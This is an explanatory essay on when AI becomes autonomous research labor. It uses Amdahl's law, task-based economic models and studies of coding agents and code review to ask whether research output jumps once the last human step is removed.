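# When AI Moves from Research Tool to Autonomous Research Labor

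## What separates an AI research tool from AI research labor?

Since about 2023, many researchers have used large language models to search the literature, program experiments and draft papers. In most of these uses the AI is a research tool: a person runs the project, and the AI speeds up or improves some of its steps. AI becomes research labor when it takes a task from assignment to a checked result without a person acting in between. The difference matters because one AI system can run as thousands of instances at once, and each may get through a problem faster than a person would. People disagree about whether these advantages raise research output gradually, as the tools improve, or only once people no longer take part between assignment and result. The question matters most in research on AI itself, where a result can improve the systems that do the research.

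In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularizing it from 2001 on and perhaps with inventing it. The idea stayed theoretical for half a century, but by 2026 a company called Recursive had made it a business, as *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected terms from more than two dozen publications and found that most were never adopted by anyone else. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky wanted a name for AI that automates essentially all the human work behind scientific progress. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom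 Davidson set the threshold at AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. That same month Jack Clark, a co-author of the piece, called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, a compounding rise in the productivity of AI companies. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, a claim that is plausible only in something like the prosaic sense. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues instead study self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor or computing power. They distinguish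 this from full automation because a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if new ideas became harder to find.

### One project, with a person and without

In a small AI research project, a researcher might test whether a small language model learns just as well without near-duplicate pages in its training data, which she suspects waste computing power. She chooses this question over a dozen others and designs a test with two versions of the data, one model size, a measure of accuracy, and several runs of each version so that luck does not decide the result. She writes the code, launches the runs and waits about a day for them to finish. Then she analyzes the results, decides whether to believe them, extend the test or drop it, and writes a report. In this example, the project takes 40 hours of her working time. The table shows how many of those hours of work she would still do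 herself with each of three kinds of AI. All the hours are illustrative.

| Step | By hand | With a chatbot | With a coding agent | With an autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Design the experiment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Write the code | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Run it | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyze the results | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Decide what to do next | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
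| Report | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 32 | 14 | 0 |

A researcher using a chatbot asks for a piece of code and pastes it into her own files, which is how Anthropic describes its staff's work between 2023 and 2025. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, so it can edit files, execute commands, read the error messages and try again. She gives it an experimental design and gets back code, finished runs, plots and a draft. She still chooses the question, decides what would count as an answer, and judges whether the plots show what they seem to show. When AI works as autonomous research labor, somebody assigns a topic, such as cheaper training of small models, and the next thing a person receives is a finished, checked report.

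Dividing the last row by 40 gives the human share, which is the fraction of a project's work that people still do, measured by the hours that work took people before automation. It falls from 100% to 80%, then to 35%, then to zero. The measure is crude because it leaves out new work that automation creates. A researcher with a coding agent may spend more than 14 hours on the project, for example, because reading the agent's code wasn't part of the original 40 hours.

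A human step is any point at which a project waits for or uses a person's time, including for choosing, steering, checking and approving. If an agent finishes at two in the morning and the researcher looks at the plots at nine, the project has waited seven hours for a step that may take her five minutes. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two Purdue University researchers, describe finding this problem in their own work. They had built several generations of tools that kept them directing the work and checking each result before the next one began, and they came to think that their involvement "mostly made the agents stop and wait for us". When they gave groups of agents only a scope, some papers and an instruction to keep going, they had results within a day. Much of the work in their fields, optimization and physical science, needs no laboratory. They estimate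 that a full review of the output would take them months.

It matters that the definition of research labor requires a *checked* result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) follows two AI research projects in which agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset full papers, with people helping only with logistics such as passwords and deadlines. The human experts who read the work rejected central conclusions, including a generalization from limited experiments that one called "a huge leap". The agents did the engineering as labor, but not the project as a whole, because people still had to find the faults in the conclusions.

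### Tasks, projects and programs

Writing the training script is a task, and going from the question about duplicate pages to a report is a project. A research program is the series of projects a group takes on over months or years, along with its decisions about which to start, how much computing power each may use and when to give up. Anthropic describes its employees gaining seniority in the same order. A newcomer fixes a broken button, a more experienced employee finds out why the network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

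The same AI system can be labor at one level of research and a tool at the next. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports on twelve weeks in which agents searched for improvements to two working systems. It describes the agent as something that "replaces the researcher's weekends" but does not replace the researcher. On one system, the agents went through more than 150 rounds and established that two goals conflicted for structural reasons, so further tuning would not help. A person then designed a way around the conflict, which the paper judges the agent "could never have proposed".

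*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes agents that work to improve the protocols that let networked computers agree with one another. People set the goals and safety requirements before the search and judge the value of any apparent improvement afterwards. During the search, they watch mainly to keep a run on the wrong track from wasting hours of computing power. Unlike the other two tasks, this monitoring serves to save money, so a group with enough computing power could skip it and accept the waste. If people stopped setting the goals, however, the agents would have nothing to aim at.

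The top level is the hardest to hand over and the hardest to observe. In *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then experiments and ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. They expect little evidence about the upper levels until shortly before full automation. Their ladder also leaves out much of the work that keeps research going, such as raising money and buying hardware.

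### Augmentation, substitution and the gap between can and does

AI augments research when it raises what a human researcher produces, and substitutes for research labor when it produces the result without one. Toner and colleagues don't separate the two when they discuss partial automation because, they argue, real workflows mix human and machine contributions in complicated ways. That describes workplaces fairly, but it is inadequate for a dispute about whether something changes when the human is no longer involved.

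In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests a cleaner test, which is how far output would fall if the people were removed. In farming it would fall by 100%, as it would have a thousand years ago, because tractors do not farm by themselves. Removing the machines would also reduce output, probably by well over 90%. The two losses need not add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more useful. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines alone can first produce anything at all, "parity" for when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" for when removing the people would raise output.

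Her test and the human share can give very different results for the same laboratory. People might do 5% of the work, measured in hours, and output might still drop to zero without them if that 5% includes something every project needs. Much of the case for a threshold depends on this possibility.

There is also a gap between the work AI can do alone and the work it does alone. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, without their help and at equal cost. But "automatability does not imply automation", they write, because habits change slowly and regulators may insist on a person. Gusev and Bernal Neira's work is a small example. Some of their results came from a model that had been on public sale for almost two months, and they say they had spent the year until then building supervision that the work turned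 out not to need. An outsider who counted the human steps in their work that summer, while they were still building tools, would have underestimated what the models could do.

### What copies and speed add

Copies are instances of one AI system that work at the same time. Serial speed is how fast one instance gets through steps that must come in order. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) interviewed five researchers from leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human. That makes 900 times as much thinking, but the extra copies and the extra speed help in different ways. Thirty copies can test thirty ideas about training data side by side, but they are of little use when each result determines the next experiment. Thirtyfold speed would cut the 40 hours of the example project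 to 80 minutes, but it would not shorten the day that the chips spend training the models. The researchers thought that computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back.

An AI instance that works at human speed without stopping also puts in 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time people. A new researcher takes years to train, while another instance needs only the computing power to run it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, an economic model of AI in office and professional work, Ide and Talamàs (2023) stress that what one system has learned is immediately available on every machine that runs it, and that an improved version can replace the old one everywhere without new hardware. Instances can also work from the same notes and code. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* cites Anthropic's agent teams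 as an example of how coordination lets a single project make good use of more computing power at once.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* reports that a careless round of agent work at that scale takes hours and costs hundreds of dollars. A less obvious drawback is that copies of an AI agent know the same things. In Ide and Talamàs's model, no firm pays one AI agent to advise another, because the adviser cannot solve any problem that stumps the worker. Real systems are less uniform, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds where the first failed, but shared knowledge is still a problem when AI systems check work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

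### The claim in two strengths

There is a strict and a weak form of the claim that automated research has a threshold. In the strict form, running more copies of an AI, or running them faster, adds nothing to research output until no human steps remain. In the weak form, it adds output up to a limit set by human time, and little beyond it. The reasoning behind the weak form is Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole.

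With the coding agent, each project like the example takes 14 hours of the researcher's time and 26 of the agent's. Suppose she works 40 hours a week, has plenty of questions, and can start a new project while the agent works on an old one. One agent working the same hours at human speed can complete 40/26, or about 1.5, projects a week. Two agents could complete about three, but she has time for only 40/14, or about 2.9. Adding a third agent or making the agents ten times faster would not raise the weekly total, although faster agents would finish each project sooner.

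The strict form is therefore false in this case, since it fails at the second copy, but the weak form holds. If better agents cut her part from 14 hours to 7, the ceiling doubles without anyone removing a human step. Someone who believes only the weak form can expect smooth gains for years.

In economics, the closest match to the weak form is Ide and Talamàs's distinction between autonomous and non-autonomous AI. In their model, a person's level of knowledge is the fraction of problems they can solve alone. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, which takes some of that person's time. An AI agent is one unit of computing power with a fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do the work themselves as "co-workers" or advise a person who does it as "co-pilots", while non-autonomous agents can only advise. Ide and Talamàs assume there are more agents than people can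 use.

If the AI is non-autonomous, everybody who wants an adviser soon has one. The remaining computing power sits idle, so another unit adds nothing and the price falls to zero. If the AI is autonomous, the surplus agents work alone. In one illustration, an agent can solve 42.5% of problems, so each additional unit of computing power adds 0.425 units of output, and competition sets its price at that amount. Total output is always higher with autonomous AI.

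Three features of the model limit how well it applies to research. First, it assumes there is more work than people and machines together can do, which fits customer support better than discovery. Second, it treats AI as either autonomous or not, though Ide and Talamàs acknowledge that most real systems fall somewhere between. The model therefore cannot show whether gains build up as autonomy increases or come only with full autonomy. Third, it assumes everyone can see immediately which problems an agent has solved, so an agent that fails at 57.5% of its problems wastes only some computing power. In research, a wrong answer often looks right until somebody checks it. If a person has to do the checking, the surplus agents must again wait for human time.

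## Why does one remaining human step limit many AI copies?

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer would speed it up less than people hoped. Part of almost every program has to run in order, and extra processors don't make that part faster. The same arithmetic applies to a research group with many AI copies, where the work that people still do is the part that extra copies don't make faster.

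Take the human working time a project needed before automation and call it one unit. People still do a fraction *h* of it, the human share. AI does the rest, 1 − *h*, at *s* times human speed. The project now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*, so the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

As *s* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks toward zero and *S* approaches 1/*h*. The researcher with a coding agent in the earlier example kept 35% of the work, so no agent could speed up her projects by more than a factor of 2.9. At a human share of 10% the cap is 10, and at 1% it is 100. The cap disappears only at *h* = 0, where the project speeds up as much as the AI does.

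The speed-up approaches its cap quickly. With a human share of 10%, AI that works ten times as fast as a person gives a speed-up of 5.3, a hundred times as fast gives 9.2, and a thousand times as fast gives 9.9. So once the AI is a hundred times as fast, making it another ten times faster adds about 8% to the speed-up, while halving the human share adds over 80%.

The formula assumes that AI work can't substitute at all for the remaining human work. Economic models that allow partial substitution give looser limits. The formula also assumes that a project contains a fixed amount of work, but a researcher who can get code with almost no effort will probably run more versions of each experiment. This improves her projects without speeding them up, and the formula doesn't count that improvement.

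### A hundred researchers

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who each work 40 hours a week, and each project takes 40 hours of human work. Without AI, they finish 100 projects a week. AI then takes over 36 hours of each project, leaving people four hours to choose the question, review the design and check the result. The researchers have 4,000 hours a week between them, so they can finish at most 1,000 projects a week.

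Those 1,000 projects require 36,000 hours of AI work. About 214 copies, each working at human speed for 168 hours a week, could finish it in a week. Any additional copies would produce work that nobody has time to check.

Below the cap, each copy does the AI part of 4.7 projects a week. It also takes up about 19 hours of the researchers' time, in which they could have done almost half a project by hand. Each copy, from the first to the two-hundredth, therefore adds a net 4.2 projects a week. The laboratory finishes 310 projects a week with 50 copies, 520 with 100, and about 1,000 with either 214 or 10,000.

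So the strict form of the threshold claim fails here too, as it did for the single researcher with her coding agent. Even with a person involved in every project, output rises linearly by a factor of ten, then stops rising at the limit the weak form predicts.

At the cap, one more researcher (with a couple more copies to keep her busy) adds ten projects a week instead of one, while one more copy adds nothing. Making the copies 30 times faster doesn't raise output either; it only lets about seven of them do the work of 214. Cutting the human hours spent on each project raises the cap. At two hours per project, the cap is 2,000 projects a week, which would occupy 452 copies. At 24 minutes, it is 10,000, which would occupy about 2,360.

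I suspect real researchers would fall short of these caps, because in the example each of them judges ten different projects every week without tiring or losing track.

### Waiting for a person

In the example so far, human hours have been available the moment a project needs them. Suppose instead that the four hours come as eight half-hour check-ins, and that the project waits four working hours for each one. With AI at human speed, and counting only office hours, a project takes 36 hours of AI work, 32 of waiting and four of human work, for a total of 72 hours, compared with 40 by hand.

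AI that is 30 times faster cuts its own part of the project to 1.2 hours, but the project still takes 37.2 hours. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would take 36 hours. If AI did all 40 hours' worth of work at 30 times human speed, with no human step, the project would take 1.3 hours.

| Check-ins per project | AI work (hours) | Waiting (hours) | Human work (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
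| 8 | 1.2 | 32 | 4 | 37.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 16 | 4 | 21.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 4 | 4 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

The human share is 10% in each of the first three rows, so it's a poor guide to how long a project takes. How often the project stops matters more.

Long waits don't lower the laboratory's weekly output, as long as the researchers keep enough projects open. If the laboratory completes 1,000 projects a week and each is open for 37 of the week's 40 working hours, about 930 are open at once, or nine per researcher. But adding copies can lengthen the waits. A researcher with free time can answer an agent soon after it stops, but once her week is full, finished work builds up faster with each new copy.

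Waiting does the most damage when each result determines the next experiment, because then nobody can hide it by keeping nine projects open. A working year has about 2,000 hours. One researcher working by hand can finish 50 projects in a row in that time. With AI that is 30 times faster and eight check-ins per project, the number is 54. With no human steps the AI could work around the clock and finish about 6,500, if the experiments themselves took no time on the chips. (They do take time, so the real figure would be far lower.)

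This is the example's most favorable case for a threshold, and even here some of the gains come before the last check-in is removed. Going from eight check-ins to one makes the chain four times as fast, and removing the last one multiplies that speed by seven.

### What happened when code became cheap

Software companies have faced something like the hundred-researcher example, because coding agents made writing code much faster than reading it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

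The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers adopted the AI tools in different months, the researchers could compare each person's output before and after adoption, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

The company reached its target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI. Their main estimate, which removes whatever affected everyone in a given month, is a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods give smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI use grew much faster than output. Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7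 times. Output nearing a cap could explain this gap, but so could agents taking on bigger jobs, and the median pull request did grow from 35 lines to 61.

The evidence on review is more direct. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. These figures suggest that merges would have slowed to the reviewers' pace if careful human review had remained compulsory. They didn't, because the company let more changes skip human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

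The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total had tripled, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21/39), but that was not much more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many as before without comment. Among changes that received comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise and 114 at the worst point.

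The company hit the cap on careful human review, then stopped requiring it for much of its code. Amdahl's formula doesn't include this option. Whether it is a good one depends on how soon mistakes show up and how easily people can undo them. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but they say this measure could miss defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. Dropping review is probably riskier in research than in software, because a bad code change often breaks something visible and an engineer can reverse it, while a wrong conclusion about which training data to use may shape a laboratory's next ten experiments before anyone doubts it.

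The study has other limits as evidence about research. It covers one company with no cap on its AI budget, and He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI. A pull request is also closer to a task than to a project, so the study provides little evidence about choosing what to work on.

AI review also adds its own human step. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 89% of respondents said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. Between 39% and 46% used AI to draft review comments that a person then handled, and only 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. The survey doesn't support the idea that AI review eliminates the volume problem. However, its correlations can't establish cause and effect, and the interviews suggest that heavy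 volume may lead teams to adopt AI review.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, follows the gains into later steps of the work. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. It compares people who adopted an AI tool with similarly active people from exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer supervises.

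| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved units of work) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% |

Adding unsupervised agents brings the cumulative rise in commits to 180%, compared with 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The release figure excludes these agents because they can't publish releases themselves.

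Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. They call automation "partial" when AI output counts only as far as people have reviewed it, as in the hundred-researcher example, and "full" when no review is needed. The data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output from below and human effort, a low value that means one can't easily replace the other. Under their formula, if the lower stage carried 90% of the weight in the next one and AI made its output unlimited, output at the next stage would rise only about 2.2-fold. Amdahl's law gives a cap of 10-fold for a human share of 10%. Much of the difference arises because the formula holds human effort at the later stages fixed, while the hundred researchers moved all their spare hours into checking.

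The human bottleneck is inferred from the shape of the decline, because the data don't record how long anybody spent reviewing. Other factors could also explain the decline. Coding agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the first row, and developers may have no reason to publish more versions of a program that already does its job. The effect on releases also differs by tool. People who adopted Claude Code released 29% more, while the effect was close to zero for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent. Four app marketplaces had more new apps but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may take time to find them.

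The study is suggestive at best for research. A laboratory with a long list of open questions has more use for extra finished projects than a programmer has for extra releases. Many of the developers were also occasional users, and those who were already the most active gained the least from interactive agents, making 62% more commits compared with 217% more for the least active. Staff at an AI company are probably more like the most active developers. The study's coding records stop in March 2026 and those of the single company in April, so neither shows how far later models have moved the cap.

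### The argument over AI 2027

In spring 2025 the same formula was central to an argument about much larger numbers. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, came with a forecast of how quickly AI would accelerate AI research as it passed a series of milestones. The forecast's median estimates were that people working without AI would need 19 years to get from a "superhuman AI researcher" to a "superintelligent" one, and another 95 to get from there to an AI far better than people at everything. In the forecast, AI would shorten this to a few years by multiplying the pace of research.

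*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay from April 2025, objects that speed-ups this large require nearly every part of the work to speed up. Rearranging the formula gives the largest share of the work that could stay at its old pace. The last column converts that share into hours for a 40-hour project.

| Milestone | Forecast speed-up | Largest share left at the old pace | In a 40-hour project |
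|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 20% | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 4% | 96 minutes |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 0.4% | 10 minutes |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000× | 0.05% | 72 seconds |

The essayist thinks AI research contains too many different activities for AI to speed it up 2,000 times, and describes a forecast of that size as "pricing to perfection". Besides running experiments, people collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of this will be harder to automate than the rest. The essayist gave an example with 200 activities in the discussion under the essay. If AI is no better than people at ten of them, and those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can't go more than 100 times faster, however quickly AI does the rest.

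Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this misreads the milestones, which are defined by the AI's weakest relevant skill. A system counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it outdoes human researchers even at the task that would otherwise hold everything up, so by definition the ten hard-to-automate activities are no longer bottlenecks when the milestone is reached. The essayist agreed. The follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after a milestone, and says that the broader definition might mean a longer wait to reach one.

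I think Greenblatt's reply is correct, but only because it defines the milestone as coming after the last human step. Before the milestone, people still do some of the work and the cap applies. Neither side disputes that, so the disagreement is about how long that period lasts.

Another reply was that speed raises the cap. Suppose the AI is only as good as a person at the ten stubborn activities but runs 30 times faster. Then even that 1% of the work speeds up 30-fold, and the cap rises from 100 to 3,000. This requires the AI to be good enough to do the activities at all, and the essayist answered that for some time it won't be. The essayist argued that if AI chooses experiments badly, a large number of very fast copies may be of little use, and people will have to keep choosing the experiments.

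The comment *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* suggests that people have bottlenecks too, and that AI might be good at exactly those. Suppose 199 activities take people a year each and one takes them 100 years, all done in parallel. AI that is half as good at some of the 199 but a hundred times better at the slow one would finish in two years instead of 100. The essayist asked which activity in AI research is that slow and can't be split among more people, and the commenter didn't name one.

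The forecast's own reply, which I find more interesting, is that some steps do stay slow but choosing better experiments can make up for them. Suppose writing and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all. By Amdahl's law, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace of research. But if AI picks much better experiments, progress can more than double, because each experiment yields more information.

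The formula does leave this out. Amdahl's law limits how many projects get done, not how much each is worth. In the hundred-researcher example, suppose one project in ten produces a useful result, so the 1,000 projects a week yield 100. If AI advice on what to try raises the rate to three in ten, the yield triples while the cap on projects stays the same. An AI research tool could do this without removing any human step. The rate can't go above ten in ten, so any further gain has to come from bigger findings.

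The size of the difference is a guess, since nobody in the exchange offered a measurement. One commenter suggested that the median employee of an AI company is perhaps ten times worse than the best at getting results from a given amount of computing power. Extending that gap beyond the human range, the commenter thought much better judgment and flawless execution could make experiments over 100 times more useful. Lifland added that he expects "research taste", the judgment about which experiments are worth running, to carry over fairly well from one area to another, which would make it less likely that a few activities remain hard to automate.

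The essayist mainly doubted the timing, because choosing good experiments is a more advanced skill than running them and will probably arrive well after it. The twelve-week trial of agents on working systems, described earlier, fits this view, since the agents found a conflict but a person had to come up with the way around it. If the skills arrive in that order, AI will for some years produce experiments faster than people can judge which ones were worth doing.

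## Does output jump when the last human step goes?

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, so extra code can't make up for missing judgment. Researchers can usually trade some of one for the other. Someone who can run fifty experiments can choose them less carefully than someone who can run only one. Economists account for this with a task model, which describes research as a long list of tasks and includes a number for how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. They can use the model to calculate how output changes as people hand over more of the tasks, up to the last one.

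### Unlimited AI labor

Suppose research consists of a great many equally important tasks, spread along a line from 0 to 1, and *y(i)* is the amount of labor that goes into task *i*. Output is

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 y(i)^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\,di\right)^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

Here *s* is that number, the elasticity of substitution. At *s* = 0 the scarcest task alone sets output, as in the recipe. Between 0 and 1, extra work on the other tasks helps somewhat. When people do every task, they spread their labor, *L*, evenly, so each task gets *L* and output is also *L*.

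Now AI takes over a share *a* of the tasks and has unlimited labor to put into them. With *s* below 1, the exponent inside the integral is negative, and an infinite number raised to a negative power is zero. The automated tasks therefore vanish from the sum, which means they no longer hold output back, though they can't push it to infinity either. People move to the tasks that remain, so each of those gets *L*/(1 − *a*). Putting that into the formula and dividing by *L* gives output relative to humans alone:

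$$\frac{Y}{L} = (1-a)^{-\frac{1}{1-s}}$$

The same factor appears in a model of the whole American economy by two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

| Share of tasks AI does | Output at *s* = 0 (Amdahl's law) | Output at *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each time the human share falls to a tenth, output rises tenfold in the middle column and a hundredfold in the right-hand one. The figures grow without limit as the share approaches zero, so the table can't show what happens when it gets there. Output at zero can be calculated only if AI labor is finite.

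With *s* above 1, the exponent is positive, and output becomes infinite as soon as AI takes over any task. A laboratory with unlimited automated literature search, for example, would make unlimited discoveries. Output would not jump when the last human step is automated, because it would already be infinite.

Most of the evidence suggests that *s* is below 1. Jones and Tonetti note that chips hold about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income paid for the use of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted spending toward it as it got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti use an *s* of 0.3, based on studies of how easily machines replace workers in general.

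Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies a task model to research. He cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields whose median corresponds to an *s* of about 0.5, though that study varied the people on a team, not the machines. He also notes that inverting the matrix behind one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

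Output depends heavily on the exact value of *s*. When AI does 99% of the tasks, output is 100 times the human level at *s* = 0, about 720 times at 0.3 and 10,000 times at 0.5. All the estimates come from settings where people still did much of the work, so applying one to the last 1% of tasks means extrapolating well beyond the data.

### What happens if people can't move

The formula includes the gain from people moving to the remaining tasks. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats how easily they can move as uncertain and covers two extremes. Workers move without friction in the default case, while in the opposite case the remaining human tasks are as severe a bottleneck as possible.

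In the task model, workers who stay put leave each remaining task with its old amount of labor, *L*, and output relative to humans alone drops to

$$(1-a)^{-\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

At *s* = 0, this formula always gives 1, so output would not rise even if AI took over 99% of the tasks, because the people who used to do them would be idle. The 2.2-fold gain in the study of GitHub developers comes from the same formula, with *s* at 0.25 and *a* at 90%. If everyone had moved to the remaining 10%, the gain would have been about 22-fold.

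Benjamin Jones associates Amdahl's law with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, while the table above uses zero, because the two make different assumptions about whether people change tasks. With 90% of tasks automated, both give a tenfold gain. An elasticity of 0.5 gives that result if people stay on their original tasks, since other work partly makes up for the shortage in the tasks that aren't automated, while an elasticity of zero allows no such substitution and gives it only if people move to those tasks.

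Laboratories probably fall between the extremes. An engineer who used to write training code can fairly quickly learn to review it. Learning to choose a good research direction takes longer, and some people never do.

### How much automation a tenfold gain needs

Benjamin Jones assumes a fixed research budget, with a third of it spent on machines that do half of the tasks. With *s* at 0.5, making those machines infinitely good while people keep all their present tasks speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.25. Letting machines take over every human task, at their present average advantage over people, gives the same speedup. If the machines were barely worth their price, full automation would add nothing.

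Large gains require machines that are both better and more widely used. Infinitely good machines that took over a quarter of the remaining human tasks would make progress four times faster. If they took over 90%, progress would be 225 times faster. That is 2.25 times the 100 in the table, because in his setup the machines' old tasks also become free and the money saved pays for more people.

He sets a tenfold gain as his standard for "transformative" AI. At *s* = 0.5, machines must take over about half of the present human tasks to reach it, however productive they are. If they take over 60%, they would have to become about 100 times as productive as now, and if they take over 80%, about ten times. So by his numbers, a laboratory could reach a tenfold gain while people still did a fifth of today's human tasks.

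That fits poorly with the strict claim that output barely rises before the last human step is automated. The weaker claim could still be true, since a hundredfold gain needs far more automation than a tenfold one.

### Limited AI labor

A laboratory that can fully automate its work still has only so many chips. Take the Forethought scenario again and count its fast copies simply as 900 times as much AI labor as human labor. At *s* = 0, every unit of output needs one unit of work on each task. People can support 1/(1 − *a*) units and AI can support 900/*a*, so output is the smaller of the two:

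$$\frac{Y}{L} = \min\left(\frac{1}{1-a},\ \frac{900}{a}\right)$$

The human work and the AI work take equal time when people do one part in 901, or about 0.11%, of the work. In the 40-hour project about duplicate pages, that would be 2 minutes and 40 seconds. AI waits for people only when their share is larger than this.

For values of *s* above zero, the general formula is

$$\frac{Y}{L} = \left(a^{1/s}\,900^{\frac{s-1}{s}} + (1-a)^{1/s}\right)^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

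The figures below are illustrative arithmetic from these two formulas, not measurements from any laboratory.

| Human share of the work | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 109 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 480 |
| 10% | 10 | 92 | 828 |
| 1% | 100 | 841 | 897 |
| 0.11% | 901 | 901 | 901 |
| 0% | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Output doesn't jump in any column. It slips from 901 to 900 at the end, when people stop contributing their one unit of labor. The columns differ in when the gain comes. At *s* = 0, a laboratory that has automated 90% of its work has had 1% of its eventual gain, and one that has automated 99% has had 11%. At *s* = 0.5, the 99% laboratory already has 93%. At *s* = 2, automating the first tenth of the tasks adds more output than automating the rest does at *s* = 0, until the very end.

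In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth in the whole economy to speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of such weak links. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy instead automated as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model would become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links had gone.

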